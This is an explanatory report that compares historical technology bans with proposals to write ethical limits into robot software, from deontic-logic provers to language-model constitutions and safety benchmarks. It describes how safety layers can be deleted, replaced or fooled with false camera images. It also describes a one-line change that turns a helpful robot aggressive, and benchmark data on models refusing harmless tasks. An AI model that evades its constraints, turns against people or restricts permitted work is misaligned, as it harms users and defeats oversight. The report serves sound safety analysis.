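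Biological attacks have nonetheless been rare. One reason is that knowledge and ordinary equipment don't guarantee a working weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Another reason is that armies have limited use for a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own side, which may also be part of why the treaty has held among most states.

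### Cloning and gene-edited children

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that cloning an adult mammal was possible. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning over the next few years, and a divided United Nations called for a ban in a non-binding 2005 declaration. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. A company called Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never offered evidence. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned macaques, with two surviving infants from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. With so few survivors, the danger to mother and child probably deterred doctors as much as the law did.

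Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, can be done with CRISPR, a cheap tool that dates from 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had used forged ethics papers to hide the project. A third child from the project was born in 2019, and that December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey of national policies that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

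Only three gene-edited children are known to have been born, although the technique is widely available. Demand was weak because would-be parents had alternatives. Fertility clinics can screen embryos for many inherited diseases, and doctors already had a safe way to keep a father's HIV from reaching his child. The people able to do the work also belong to a small profession, and they lose their licences, funding and colleagues if they break its rules. But the sanctions came too late to prevent these births, and the children can pass the changes on to their own children.

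### The cases compared

| Case | Scarce input | Visible violations | Demand | Substitute | Enforcer | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports, relaxed in 2000 | None, though US firms led the market | Commercial exports yes, private copying rarely | Strong and growing | Foreign products | US government alone | 805 foreign products by 1999, but slower adoption in ordinary software |
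| DeCSS, 1999–2004 | None after one key leaked | Public sites yes, private copies no | Strong | Licensed players | Film industry, through the courts | Nearly 500 linked sites within six months of the order |
| Prohibition, 1920–33 | None | Breweries and bars more than home stills | Very strong | Legal soft drinks, a poor one | About 1,500 federal agents at first, plus local police | Drinking down about 70%, later 30–40% |
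| Nuclear weapons, treaty from 1970 | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Often, through plants and tests | Strong in a few states | A nuclear-armed ally | IAEA and the major powers | Nine armed states |
| Biological weapons, treaty from 1975 | None, though skill is rare | Hardly | Weak in most states | Other weapons | No inspectorate | One huge secret programme, few attacks |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Specialist skill and clinics | Mostly after a birth | Weak | Embryo screening, donors | National authorities and the profession | No confirmed clone, three known edited children |

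Scarcity helps, but of the six bans, only the nuclear one relied on a scarce material. The bans on cloning and gene editing have mostly held without a scarce material because few people wanted to break them, and those who were able to had a lot to lose. Where demand was strong and nothing essential was scarce, as with encryption, DVDs and alcohol, the restrictions reduced or delayed use at best.

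That pattern is discouraging for AI, which people and governments want very much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the means to halt dangerous AI worldwide, but concedes that there is no perfect historical analogy. Earlier cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to companies and armies well before development would have to stop.

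### How researchers choose cases of restraint

Six famous cases can't show how often restraint works. Researchers on two projects have looked for more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes technologies that people dropped because they didn't work or cost too much. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then pick promising ones to study.

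*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three such studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Safety rules raised the cost of building US nuclear power plants about tenfold. Vaccine makers did not deliberately infect volunteers to speed up covid trials, although doing so might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved thousands of lives. In all three cases, a strong social norm backed the rules or took their place.

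The sums are large, but Korzekwa mainly questions who would have received them. Everyone benefits from a cooler planet, so no single company gave up a trillion dollars. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a much stronger incentive to go ahead.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has assembled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, declined to build or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He warns that many need much more analysis, and that some may have failed for ordinary reasons such as cost or bureaucratic rivalry. *Efficacy of AI Activism* sets out criteria for a good analogy to AI restraint and then examines six cases involving protest.

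Searching for cases of restraint can show that restraint is possible and suggest what causes it, but not how often it succeeds, because researchers leave out the tempting technologies that nobody held back from developing. Calculating a success rate would require a list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to whether they were later restrained, and no such list exists.

The historical record probably undercounts both restraint and cheating. Weapons that governments rejected in closed meetings leave little trace, while those they built, such as the hydrogen bomb, are well known, so people probably underestimate how often governments hold back. Secret violations, however, make bans look more effective than they are. The world learned of Biopreparat through a leak and defectors, and of the gene-edited twins because a journalist found the trial's registration and He Jiankui then announced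 the births. A better-hidden programme would appear in the table as compliance. Nobody knows how many states have secretly violated the biological weapons treaty, so its apparent success since 1992 deserves less confidence than the count of nuclear-armed states, which rests partly on tests that seismometers can detect.

### Which cases AI resembles

Published model weights and robot software are most like PGP and DeCSS. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a court order can stop the publisher but can't remove the copies other people already have. The largest open models are easier to restrict than PGP, which ran on any home computer. A model with trillions of weights needs a rented server, and a government can regulate the company that rents it out. Old copies of models and robot software also lose their value faster than old encryption programs. A 1990s encryption program with a long key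 still protected messages years later, but people who want the best robot policy will soon need a newer one, which somebody has to train.

Building an SO-101 robot arm resembles home brewing, since the parts are ordinary goods and the builder works indoors. A law against selling finished robots might reduce their number considerably, as Prohibition at first reduced drinking. However, police would have fewer chances to notice a robot owner, who has to build the machine only once, than a drinker, who has to keep buying or brewing.

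Large training runs are more like uranium enrichment, because they need equipment from very few suppliers and facilities that are hard to hide. But chips have many legitimate uses, while uranium enriched to 90% has very few. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may be difficult to tell from one updating a search engine. The computation needed for a given level of AI also falls several-fold a year, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has stayed much the same since 1945. And stolen model weights can be copied any number of times, which is not true of a stolen bomb.

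A government that trained a forbidden model in secret would be doing what the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on spies and whistleblowers where inspections fail. The Soviet precedent is discouraging, because an organisation of tens of thousands kept its secret from most of the world for about fifteen years. A large data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, because it uses as much electricity as a town. But outsiders may still be unable to prove what happens inside a site they have found, as they were at Sverdlovsk, a known military site.

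The same draft's limits on AI research would depend on something like the restraint that has prevented human cloning. The draft lists a few hundred people as critical to frontier AI, a group small enough for professional norms to matter. But the taboos on cloning and atmospheric cooling formed while few careers depended on that work, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work as well in a field where so many people have already invested their careers. AI researchers also don't need a licence, which a doctor who clones a child risks losing, and companies pay them extremely well for the work a treaty would forbid.

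## Formal designs: writing limits into a robot's language or operating system

A government could let people build robots but require every robot to run software that limits what it can do. The owner of an SO-101 arm could still print the parts and train a policy, but the software would block certain actions no matter who ordered them. Hobbyists and manufacturers would lose much less than under a ban. The approach depends on the software being able to recognise a forbidden action and on people not being able to simply replace it.

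### Who has proposed a legal requirement

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made an early call for such a law in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He wanted a public movement for "regulating the motives of intelligent machines", as a middle way between the ban Joy had called for and no regulation. He thought a ban would get harder to enforce as the technology became easier to build in secret. He wanted governments to fund regulated research instead, so that it would outcompete any outlaw project. Regulated superintelligent machines could then help to detect the outlaws, though this works only if the regulated machines are built first.

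In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, the law professor Frank Pasquale argues that a robot's original creator "should be obliged to build in certain constraints on the code's evolution". The constraints would record whatever influenced the robot's behaviour and prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who disabled them would become responsible for the robot's wrongdoing.

Neither proposal describes what form the constraints should take. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, are much more specific: "Every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate." But this is an engineering requirement, and they don't say which authority would enforce it or what the penalty would be. A mandated language in the full sense would combine Pasquale's legal duty with a technical design like theirs.

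A 2016 draft report for the European Parliament held that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics had to bind designers, producers and operators, because "those laws cannot be converted into machine code". Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, agreed that nobody could program the laws as Asimov had worded them, but added that the report had overlooked the more modest option of putting *parts* of our legal and moral codes into software.

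### Asimov's laws and Legal Machine Language

Asimov set out his Three Laws in the 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In the story, a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. Its duties to obey and to protect itself balance out, so it runs in circles until a human walks into danger and the First Law overrides the other two. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the story as an example of the tension between safety and performance.

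Weng, Chen and Sun (2008), in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, looked for a better basis for robot safety law. In a 2019 version of the chapter, Weng and colleagues doubt that a model based on Asimov's laws could be enough. Their main concern is open texture, the vagueness of any rule in cases its author did not foresee. The more freely a robot moves among people, the more such cases it will meet. They call the ability to deal with this risk "Safety Intelligence".

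A proposed "Legal Machine Language" would work on signals from the robot's sensors and actuators instead of verbal commandments. Roboticists would build a reflex system modelled on animal nerves, and legal scholars would define what counts as safe. For example, a rule might make a robot's arm let go whenever the force on its gripper passed a certain limit.

This division of labour is sensible because lawyers can debate a force limit and engineers can test it. It suits harms that show up directly in sensor readings, such as crushing or burning, but does little to stop a robot from gently handing peanuts to someone with an allergy. Even a numerical limit has some open texture, because a grip that is safe for an adult's hand may injure a baby's.

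The Foresight Institute illustrated the problem in a comment on a related paper by Weng. Two men drink coffee at a lunch counter. The first leaves a dime for the waitress and goes to pay. The second slides the dime to his own place and leaves too. The waitress still gets the dime, the second man never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to tip. Most people would still feel that he stole something, but a robot with a list of conditions for theft would probably find none of them satisfied. The Institute concluded that a machine needs common sense to fill such gaps, and that providing it is the hard problem of AI itself. If so, writing rules in a legal language can't give a robot the judgement it needs to apply them.

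### Robots that act only on a proof

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should do only what it can prove to be ethically permissible. The robot would construct each proof in a deontic logic, a formal logic with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. People would choose which deontic logic it used.

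In the lecture slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) divides the method into four steps. Human overseers choose an ethical theory and specific rules. Logicians translate these into a deontic logic, and programmers turn the logic into working software. Before every action, the robot must then find a proof that the action is permissible, and it must be able to put that proof into plain English. If the software can't reach a verdict, the robot stops and waits for people to decide. This rule is much stricter than a list of forbidden acts, because even when nobody thought to prohibit an action, the robot can't take it without proving that it is permissible.

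Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next situation. Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. In the best outcome, the first robot leaves the life support on and the second does not delay the drug. A theorem prover checks whether that outcome follows from each of four ethical codes.

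| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot switches off life support | No |
| J* | The same, and the second robot delays the drug | No |
| O | The second robot does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | The same, and the first robot keeps life support on | Yes |

Code O, the most instructive of the four, requires nothing harmful, but it doesn't mention life support, so nobody can prove that the patient survives. The proof for O* also assumes that the robots always fulfil their strictest obligations, and engineers have to make sure that they do.

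Bringsjord and colleagues admit three difficulties. The most serious is a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963, which concerns what a machine should do after someone has already broken a rule. Write O(p) for "it ought to be that p", s for "Jones performs the surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient he will perform it". The situation is then:

1. O(s): Jones ought to perform the surgery.
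2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: Jones doesn't perform the surgery.

This situation is ordinary and has probably happened in real hospitals. But in standard deontic logic, statement 2 implies that if O(s) is true, so is O(t). Together with statement 1, that gives O(t). Statements 3 and 4 give O(¬t). Jones therefore both ought and ought not to tell the patient, which an axiom of the logic rules out. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot using this logic could "prove" every action permissible as soon as one human neglected a duty. Other deontic logics avoid the paradox, and in 2006 the three researchers were trying to adapt and automate them.

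Speed is another difficulty, because finding proofs takes longer in more expressive logics. Asimov's First Law alone needs a more expressive logic than the whole hospital example. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a real application to involve at most about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle quickly enough. The method also works only where people can write down a code. Where they can't, the paper strongly recommends keeping robots out of life-or-death situations.

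### The ethical substrate

Nine years later, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that it matters where in the robot the ethical reasoning takes place. In their story, set in 2084, a healthcare company's robots look after dying patients. The company installs a "deep-empathy" module called COLT, bought from a start-up. One robot's patient is a single father with about three months to live, whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. Among his things, the robot finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT evaluates this as the right thing to do and instructs the robot to do the same.

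COLT's makers knew how to simulate emotions but had neither the expertise nor a business reason to add general ethical reasoning. In a second story, terrorists steal a military robot with excellent ethical controls. The controls run as an ordinary program on top of the operating system, and the terrorists delete it.

The proposed remedy is a layer that separates all the robot's higher-level programs from its sensors and motors. This ethical substrate would have to approve every action the robot planned. Ideally, it would also certify every change to the software, so nobody could install a module like COLT without a check.

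For the check to work, each module must come with four pieces of information:

- the states it treats as obligatory
- the states it treats as optional
- the states it treats as forbidden
- a knowledge base of what it knows and can do.

The module can use any internal method, including a neural network or even random choice. The robot has its own three lists of what is obligatory, optional and forbidden, along with general knowledge about the world.

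A simple safety check would take one module at a time, combine its information with the robot's knowledge of the world, and use a theorem prover to check whether a contradiction follows. The substrate would instead combine the information from *all* the modules with the robot's duties and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show the difference with a robot that has COLT and a general information-gathering module called GEN.

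| Source | Statement |
|---|---|
| COLT | The robot is obliged to take care of the patient's needs |
| GEN | The patient needs money |
| GEN | The robot has no other legal way to get money |
| Robot's knowledge | Taking care of a patient who needs money means giving them money |
| Robot's knowledge | To give money, the robot must have money |
| Robot's knowledge | To have money, the robot must sell drugs or do some other, legal activity |
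| Robot's knowledge | Selling drugs is illegal |
| Robot's prohibitions | The robot may not do anything illegal |

The contradiction takes five steps:

1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs, as COLT requires.
2. The patient needs money, so the robot gives him some.
3. To give it, the robot must have it.
4. No other legal activity is open to it, so it sells drugs.
5. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot may not do anything illegal.

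COLT passes when the prover checks it alone, because COLT doesn't include the fact that the patient needs money. GEN also passes, because it contains only facts, and the prohibition on illegal acts belongs to the robot as a whole. The contradiction appears only when the prover checks all the statements together. SNARK, an ordinary theorem prover, found it easily.

The substrate could reject the new module. It could also look for the smallest set of changes that would make the statements consistent, and make those changes to the modules. But deleting the ban on illegal acts would remove the contradiction with a single change, so the substrate would also need a rule about which statements it may never alter.

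The result depends on someone having written down the right facts. According to a footnote to the story, COLT could have invented a new, equally addictive drug that no existing law covered. "Selling drugs is illegal" would then be false for that drug, so the robot could sell it without contradiction, and the substrate would allow it. The failure would come from the open texture of drug law rather than from any flaw in the prover's logic.

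Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's laboratory was adding ethical reasoning to an existing robot platform but had not built a full substrate. The reasoning was arranged in layers, from fast, shallow checks to comparisons with past decisions to slower, more powerful logics. The platform used these layers only when a situation seemed ethically charged. They concede that this fails their own requirement that every action pass through the ethical layer.

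### Machines that fetch their instructions

Merkle, who had dismissed any ban that was less than 100% effective, helped to develop a different kind of limit for machines that build copies of themselves. In most designs, each machine carries a full set of plans, as living things do. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recommends a "broadcast architecture", in which the plans stay in one central computer that sends out instructions as the work proceeds.

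The machines that receive these instructions can do very little by themselves. In a 1992 description that Freitas and Merkle quote, Merkle called them "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle explain that the central computer guides such a machine step by step through building a second one, and after enough rounds there are a great many identical remote-controlled arms. The operator can then change the instructions so that they all make something useful.

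The architecture makes each machine smaller and simpler, which was part of the reason for it. Freitas and Merkle also call it "inherently safe", because a machine that loses the signal can't function. They think its safety is especially clear when the central computer is large and under direct human control.

The design avoids having to define harm, because it limits the machine by leaving out a component. But it offers no protection against whoever runs the central computer, and it works only if the machines can't get instructions from anywhere else. An SO-101's owner, for example, can switch to a different server or run a small policy on a laptop. A broadcast rule would therefore suit microscopic machines with no room for a computer, or sealed commercial robots, much better than an arm that plugs into any PC.

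### What a checker can decide

A limit in a programming language binds only programs written in that language, and builders can easily use another. A regulator might instead inspect every robot program, whatever its language, and approve only the safe ones, but it is mathematically impossible to do this perfectly.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever order a robot's arm to hit somebody. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any given program finishes. A controller could run that program, such as a search for a very rare kind of number, with the motors disconnected, and then order the arm to hit somebody if the program finishes. The controller would be dangerous only if the program finished, so checking the controller would reveal whether it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will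 finish.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has a given nontrivial property of this kind.

The theorem still allows for a cautious checker that approves the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others, including many that are harmless. Strictly, the theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory, but trying every state of a real computer would take far too long. By 2015 researchers had proved important properties of the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and this work inspired Govindarajulu and Bringsjord. They also wanted someone to verify the substrate itself, but warned that very few people have the training to do so.

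A mandated language could make the checker's job easier by forbidding constructions that are hard to analyse, such as loops with no fixed end. That would work for simple controllers but do almost nothing about trained policies. A network like ACT performs the same fixed sequence of multiplications and additions each time it predicts a movement, so it would satisfy a ban on open-ended loops and still be just as hard to understand. Nobody knows how to write down "harm" in terms of the camera images that go into the network and the joint movements that come out, and this, rather than Rice's theorem, is the main obstacle to checking a learned policy.

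The other option is to check each action just before the robot performs it. A run-time check only has to judge the next action, not predict everything a program might ever do. But it has to be fast. If a policy like ACT plans new movements 28 times a second, each check can take only about 36 milliseconds. Bringsjord says computers can't always decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises, and calls machines "such dim reasoners" that humans have to help. If no proof exists, a prover may search forever, so the checker would need a deadline after which it refused permission. Refusal isn't always safe, for instance if the robot is holding a pan of boiling water.

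A run-time check also has to assess whole activities rather than single movements. Selling drugs consists of movements that are harmless individually, such as picking up a packet and handing it over. In a modern robot, a trained model must recognise these movements as a sale before the check can block it.

### Learned policies do not list their duties

The substrate needs every module to have a list of its duties, prohibitions and knowledge, written in logic. The SO-101's brick-and-bowl policy consists of 52 million numbers and has no such list.

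Govindarajulu and Bringsjord anticipated this objection. They reply that well-known results in logic make it possible to describe any computer program formally, whatever its internal workings, and that the declarations could come with the module or "be constructible automatically". The first point is correct but doesn't help much, because a logical description of ACT would consist of arithmetic on those 52 million numbers and would contain nothing like "take care of the patient's needs". They also give no method for constructing the declarations. A manufacturer could write them by hand, but then the substrate would be checking the manufacturer's description of the module. If COLT's makers had left out its duty of care, by mistake or to pass the check, the prover would have found no contradiction.

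Sandberg accepted that designers who want to prove a robot obeys certain principles have to give up methods that nobody can verify, such as deep neural networks. He thought this might be acceptable for most robots in society, but expected strong incentives to use unverifiable methods in some cases. That was a moderate position in 2016. Ten years later, trained networks run nearly all the robots that can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, so a law requiring provable behaviour would in practice ban those robots.

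Hibbard had rejected rules for learning machines from the start. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he compared them with the fixed rules of an expert system, an older kind of AI program, and concluded that they wouldn't work. He wanted designers to control what a machine learns to value, by rewarding it when humans are happy and penalising it when they are not. Critics objected that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would surely be better than we are at telling people from dolls. But a machine can know the difference and still pursue whatever its training happened to reward. An inspector would also find a machine's values harder to check than a written rule, which makes them difficult to regulate.

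### Replacing the substrate

All these designs depend on the limits staying in place. In the safer of the two futures that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe, thieves can't strip the ethical controls out of the stolen military robot, because such re-engineering "is simply not possible". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make this a premise of the story but don't show how to achieve it. They acknowledge the danger, pointing out that many cars have built-in speed limiters and that the internet provides instructions for disabling them without making the car any harder to drive. They expect people to value removing ethical controls from a military robot far more than driving very fast.

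They answer that engineers need access to the operating system, which their own laboratory didn't have for any healthcare or military robot. A limit at that level is harder to remove than an add-on program, and it would probably keep a hospital's IT department from turning it off for convenience. It wouldn't stop people who can replace the operating system, as the SO-101's owner can.

To prevent owners from replacing the software, a manufacturer would have to put a lock in the hardware, such as a motor controller that accepts commands only from approved software. That is feasible for a factory-built humanoid. For home-built robots, the law would have to cover every hobby servo, including those in model boats, and it would not affect people who own older motors. Even control of the hardware might not be enough, as the US government found with the Clipper Chip.

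Pasquale's rule makes whoever disables a robot's constraint responsible for what the robot then does, so it can work even if the constraint can be disabled. This liability would give a hospital or a delivery company a strong reason to leave the constraint alone. It would hardly deter a thief who has stolen a robot to hurt someone, because the thief already expects to break the law.

### Written constitutions for robot models

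Sermanet and colleagues recount that in 2009 roboticists thought Asimov's laws were impossible to program because the laws were in ordinary English. Language models have removed that obstacle, and a developer can now give a robot's model a list of rules in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a robot constitution.

*AutoRT* (2024) describes an early constitution for robots that find their own tasks. Each robot drives to a spot near some objects, and one model describes the scene in words. A language model, instructed to follow the constitution, then proposes tasks. The foundational rules are inspired by Asimov. Safety rules list tasks that are unsafe or unwanted given what the robots can currently do. Embodiment rules describe the limits of the robot's body, so that a one-armed robot doesn't try to hold a fridge open while taking out a drink. A final rule contains any command from a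 human.

The people who wrote those rules by hand could not foresee every situation. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, generate rules from examples. They start with a photograph of an ordinary room and ask a model how to make the scene more dangerous, perhaps by putting a chainsaw on the table. An image generator then edits the photograph to show the change. The first model generates good and bad instructions for the new scene and writes a rule against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." A program can assemble a constitution by going through thousands of these rules and adding each one only if the list doesn't already cover it and it doesn't conflict with any rule already there.

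The same researchers also have a way of dealing with open texture. A model searches for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, a robot that followed Asimov's First Law strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because an incision injures the patient. The amended law requires it to minimise harm. This can close many gaps before a robot encounters them, but only those the model can find. After about ten rounds, the rules also tend to become general and wordy, and "minimise harm" leaves the robot a great deal to interpret.

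Applying a constitution is simple. The developer puts its text at the start of the model's prompt and asks whether a given instruction would violate it. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answers that this violates the constitution because an unattended stove is a fire hazard, cites the relevant rule, and suggests turning the stove off first.

This comes close to the substrate's check, but it relies on a trained model's judgement rather than a proof. The model can apply a vague rule to a kitchen it has never seen, which a theorem prover can't do unless someone describes the kitchen in logic. However, nobody can guarantee that the model's next judgement will be right, and in tests the models' judgements matched people's often but not always.

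The constitution also needs protection from tampering. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a "safety brain", a guarded and physically separate module between the robot's main model and its motors. It would check every instruction against the constitution and block any that violated it. This is essentially an ethical substrate with a language model in place of the theorem prover. They built only some secondary checks against the constitution, and they warn that the module would fail if an attacker could feed it false camera images.

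Google DeepMind's released models rely on several layers of safety measures. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an earlier generation of the company's robot models, which reason about safety before the robot acts and are combined with lower-level systems that prevent collisions. The collision systems are closer to the reflexes that Weng and colleagues had in mind, and engineers can test them against existing industrial standards.

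Sermanet and colleagues want different constitutions for different robots. A factory may want its machines to freeze whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work close to patients. The researchers consider it an advantage that people can read and change the text. A legislature could therefore require a few clauses and leave the rest to the owner. But a malicious owner can also delete the text. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add the required clauses to every request, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model decides what goes into the prompt.

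## Trials of built-in limits in the laboratory and in products on sale

An ethical substrate or a robot constitution is useful only if it detects danger and the owner leaves it in place. Researchers have tested robots and robot models on both points. Manufacturers have also sold drones, copiers and cars with built-in limits, which gives some idea of how many owners tolerate such limits.

### One line of code

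At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot that helps people and then tried to turn it against them (*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, 2016). Their experiment imitates a shell game in which a swindler hides a ball under one of two cups and the player has a robot assistant that can see where it is. Two humanoid Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, stood in a small arena with two spots on the floor that served as buttons. The red one played the human, and the blue one played the assistant and was the only one that knew which button would win.

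About once a second, the assistant's "ethical layer" considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either one. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up. It worked out from the red robot's direction which button it was heading for, and assumed that it would follow any pointing. The layer then scored each outcome using d, the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the losing button:

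score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot on the losing button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The ethical version of the assistant counted only the red robot's score. If the red robot was walking towards the losing button, doing nothing would lead to a score of about 0.08 and pointing at the other button would lead to almost 1, so the assistant waved its arms and pointed.

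Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determines whose score counts.

| Version | Score it maximises | Red robot heads for the losing button | Red robot heads for the winning button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The red robot's | Points at the winning button | Does nothing |
| Competitive | Its own | Walks to the winning button | Walks to the winning button |
| Aggressive | Minus the red robot's | Does nothing | Points at the losing button |

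Adding a minus sign was enough to produce the aggressive version, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Similarly, if someone replaced an ethical substrate's list of forbidden acts with a list of harmful duties, the theorem prover would enforce those duties just as strictly.

The experiment was small, with three repetitions of each situation, and a machine programmed to follow advice stood in for the human. Vanderelst and Winfield also had the source code, so they did not show that a stranger could change a locked commercial robot as easily. They thought it feasible to make a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server or shut down, but unlikely that this would deter determined designers or hackers.

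The researchers concluded that engineers cannot prevent unethical robots by themselves and that laws are also needed. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second, because it did not test whether a law would deter anyone.

When Winfield, Michael and colleagues reviewed the field in *Machine Ethics*, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of robots of this kind, all in constrained laboratory settings and with very limited ethics. In one, from Bringsjord's group, a robot guarding a prisoner of war had to decide whether to answer an attack with violence. Winfield and colleagues considered perception a major remaining problem, since a robot has to notice that a person is at risk before it can apply any rule about risk.

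### How well robot models recognise danger

Language models can now read rules in plain English and interpret photographs, so researchers can test perception on a much larger scale. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's successor to the safety test that came with its robot constitutions. Its written part has 319 scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals, including one in which a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether an action would make things safer, with a top score of 74%.

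The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. For example, a model might have to point at the objects that a robot with a 20-kilogram lifting limit could pick up. The models broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Many mistakes concerned the shape of the gripper. Smaller models, the kind that can run on board a robot, generally did worse.

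Jindal and colleagues considerably reduced a Gemini robotics model's violation rate by training it on just 200 further examples, after which the rate was lower than that of any major model they tested. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the newer model outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

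Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the model of that name, forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* adds that the feature that stops robots near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A law that required every robot to use such a feature would therefore demand more of the software than its developer guarantees.

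*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent scores. It tested 16 models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The models could go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, they could also recover from a mistake or call a human. To get full marks, a model had to choose the right response, identify the danger and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with full marks on 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences.

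| Model | Sequences fully right | Harmful tasks accepted | Harmless tasks needlessly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0% | 71.9% |

The large closed models almost never accepted a harmful task, but they often restricted harmless ones. RoboBrain2.0-7B, a small open model made for robots, often accepted harmful ones. After Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on a safety collection of 40,000 examples, it stopped accepting harmful tasks but needlessly restricted nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones (bottom row). Owners might well look for a way to switch off a limit that restricts harmless chores such as washing dishes.

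These scores come from generated video scenes, and another model graded many of the answers, though it agreed with human experts about 93% of the time. The scores also measure decisions, so a robot could decide correctly and still knock over a glass.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely simulated robot arms moved. It counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the arm pressed on something with a force of more than 200 newtons, pushed an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres, or tilted an object it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen control policies for tabletop tasks completed over 90% of their tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In a kitchen simulation, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. In a small pilot, a real SO-101 arm also completed some tasks unsafely.

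Some of these violations are harmless, such as a salt shaker moving 6 millimetres. But the rules are numerical, like the force limits in Weng and colleagues' Legal Machine Language, so a regulator could check compliance without knowing how the policy works. Fan and colleagues also used the rules as training signals, which raised one policy's share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%.

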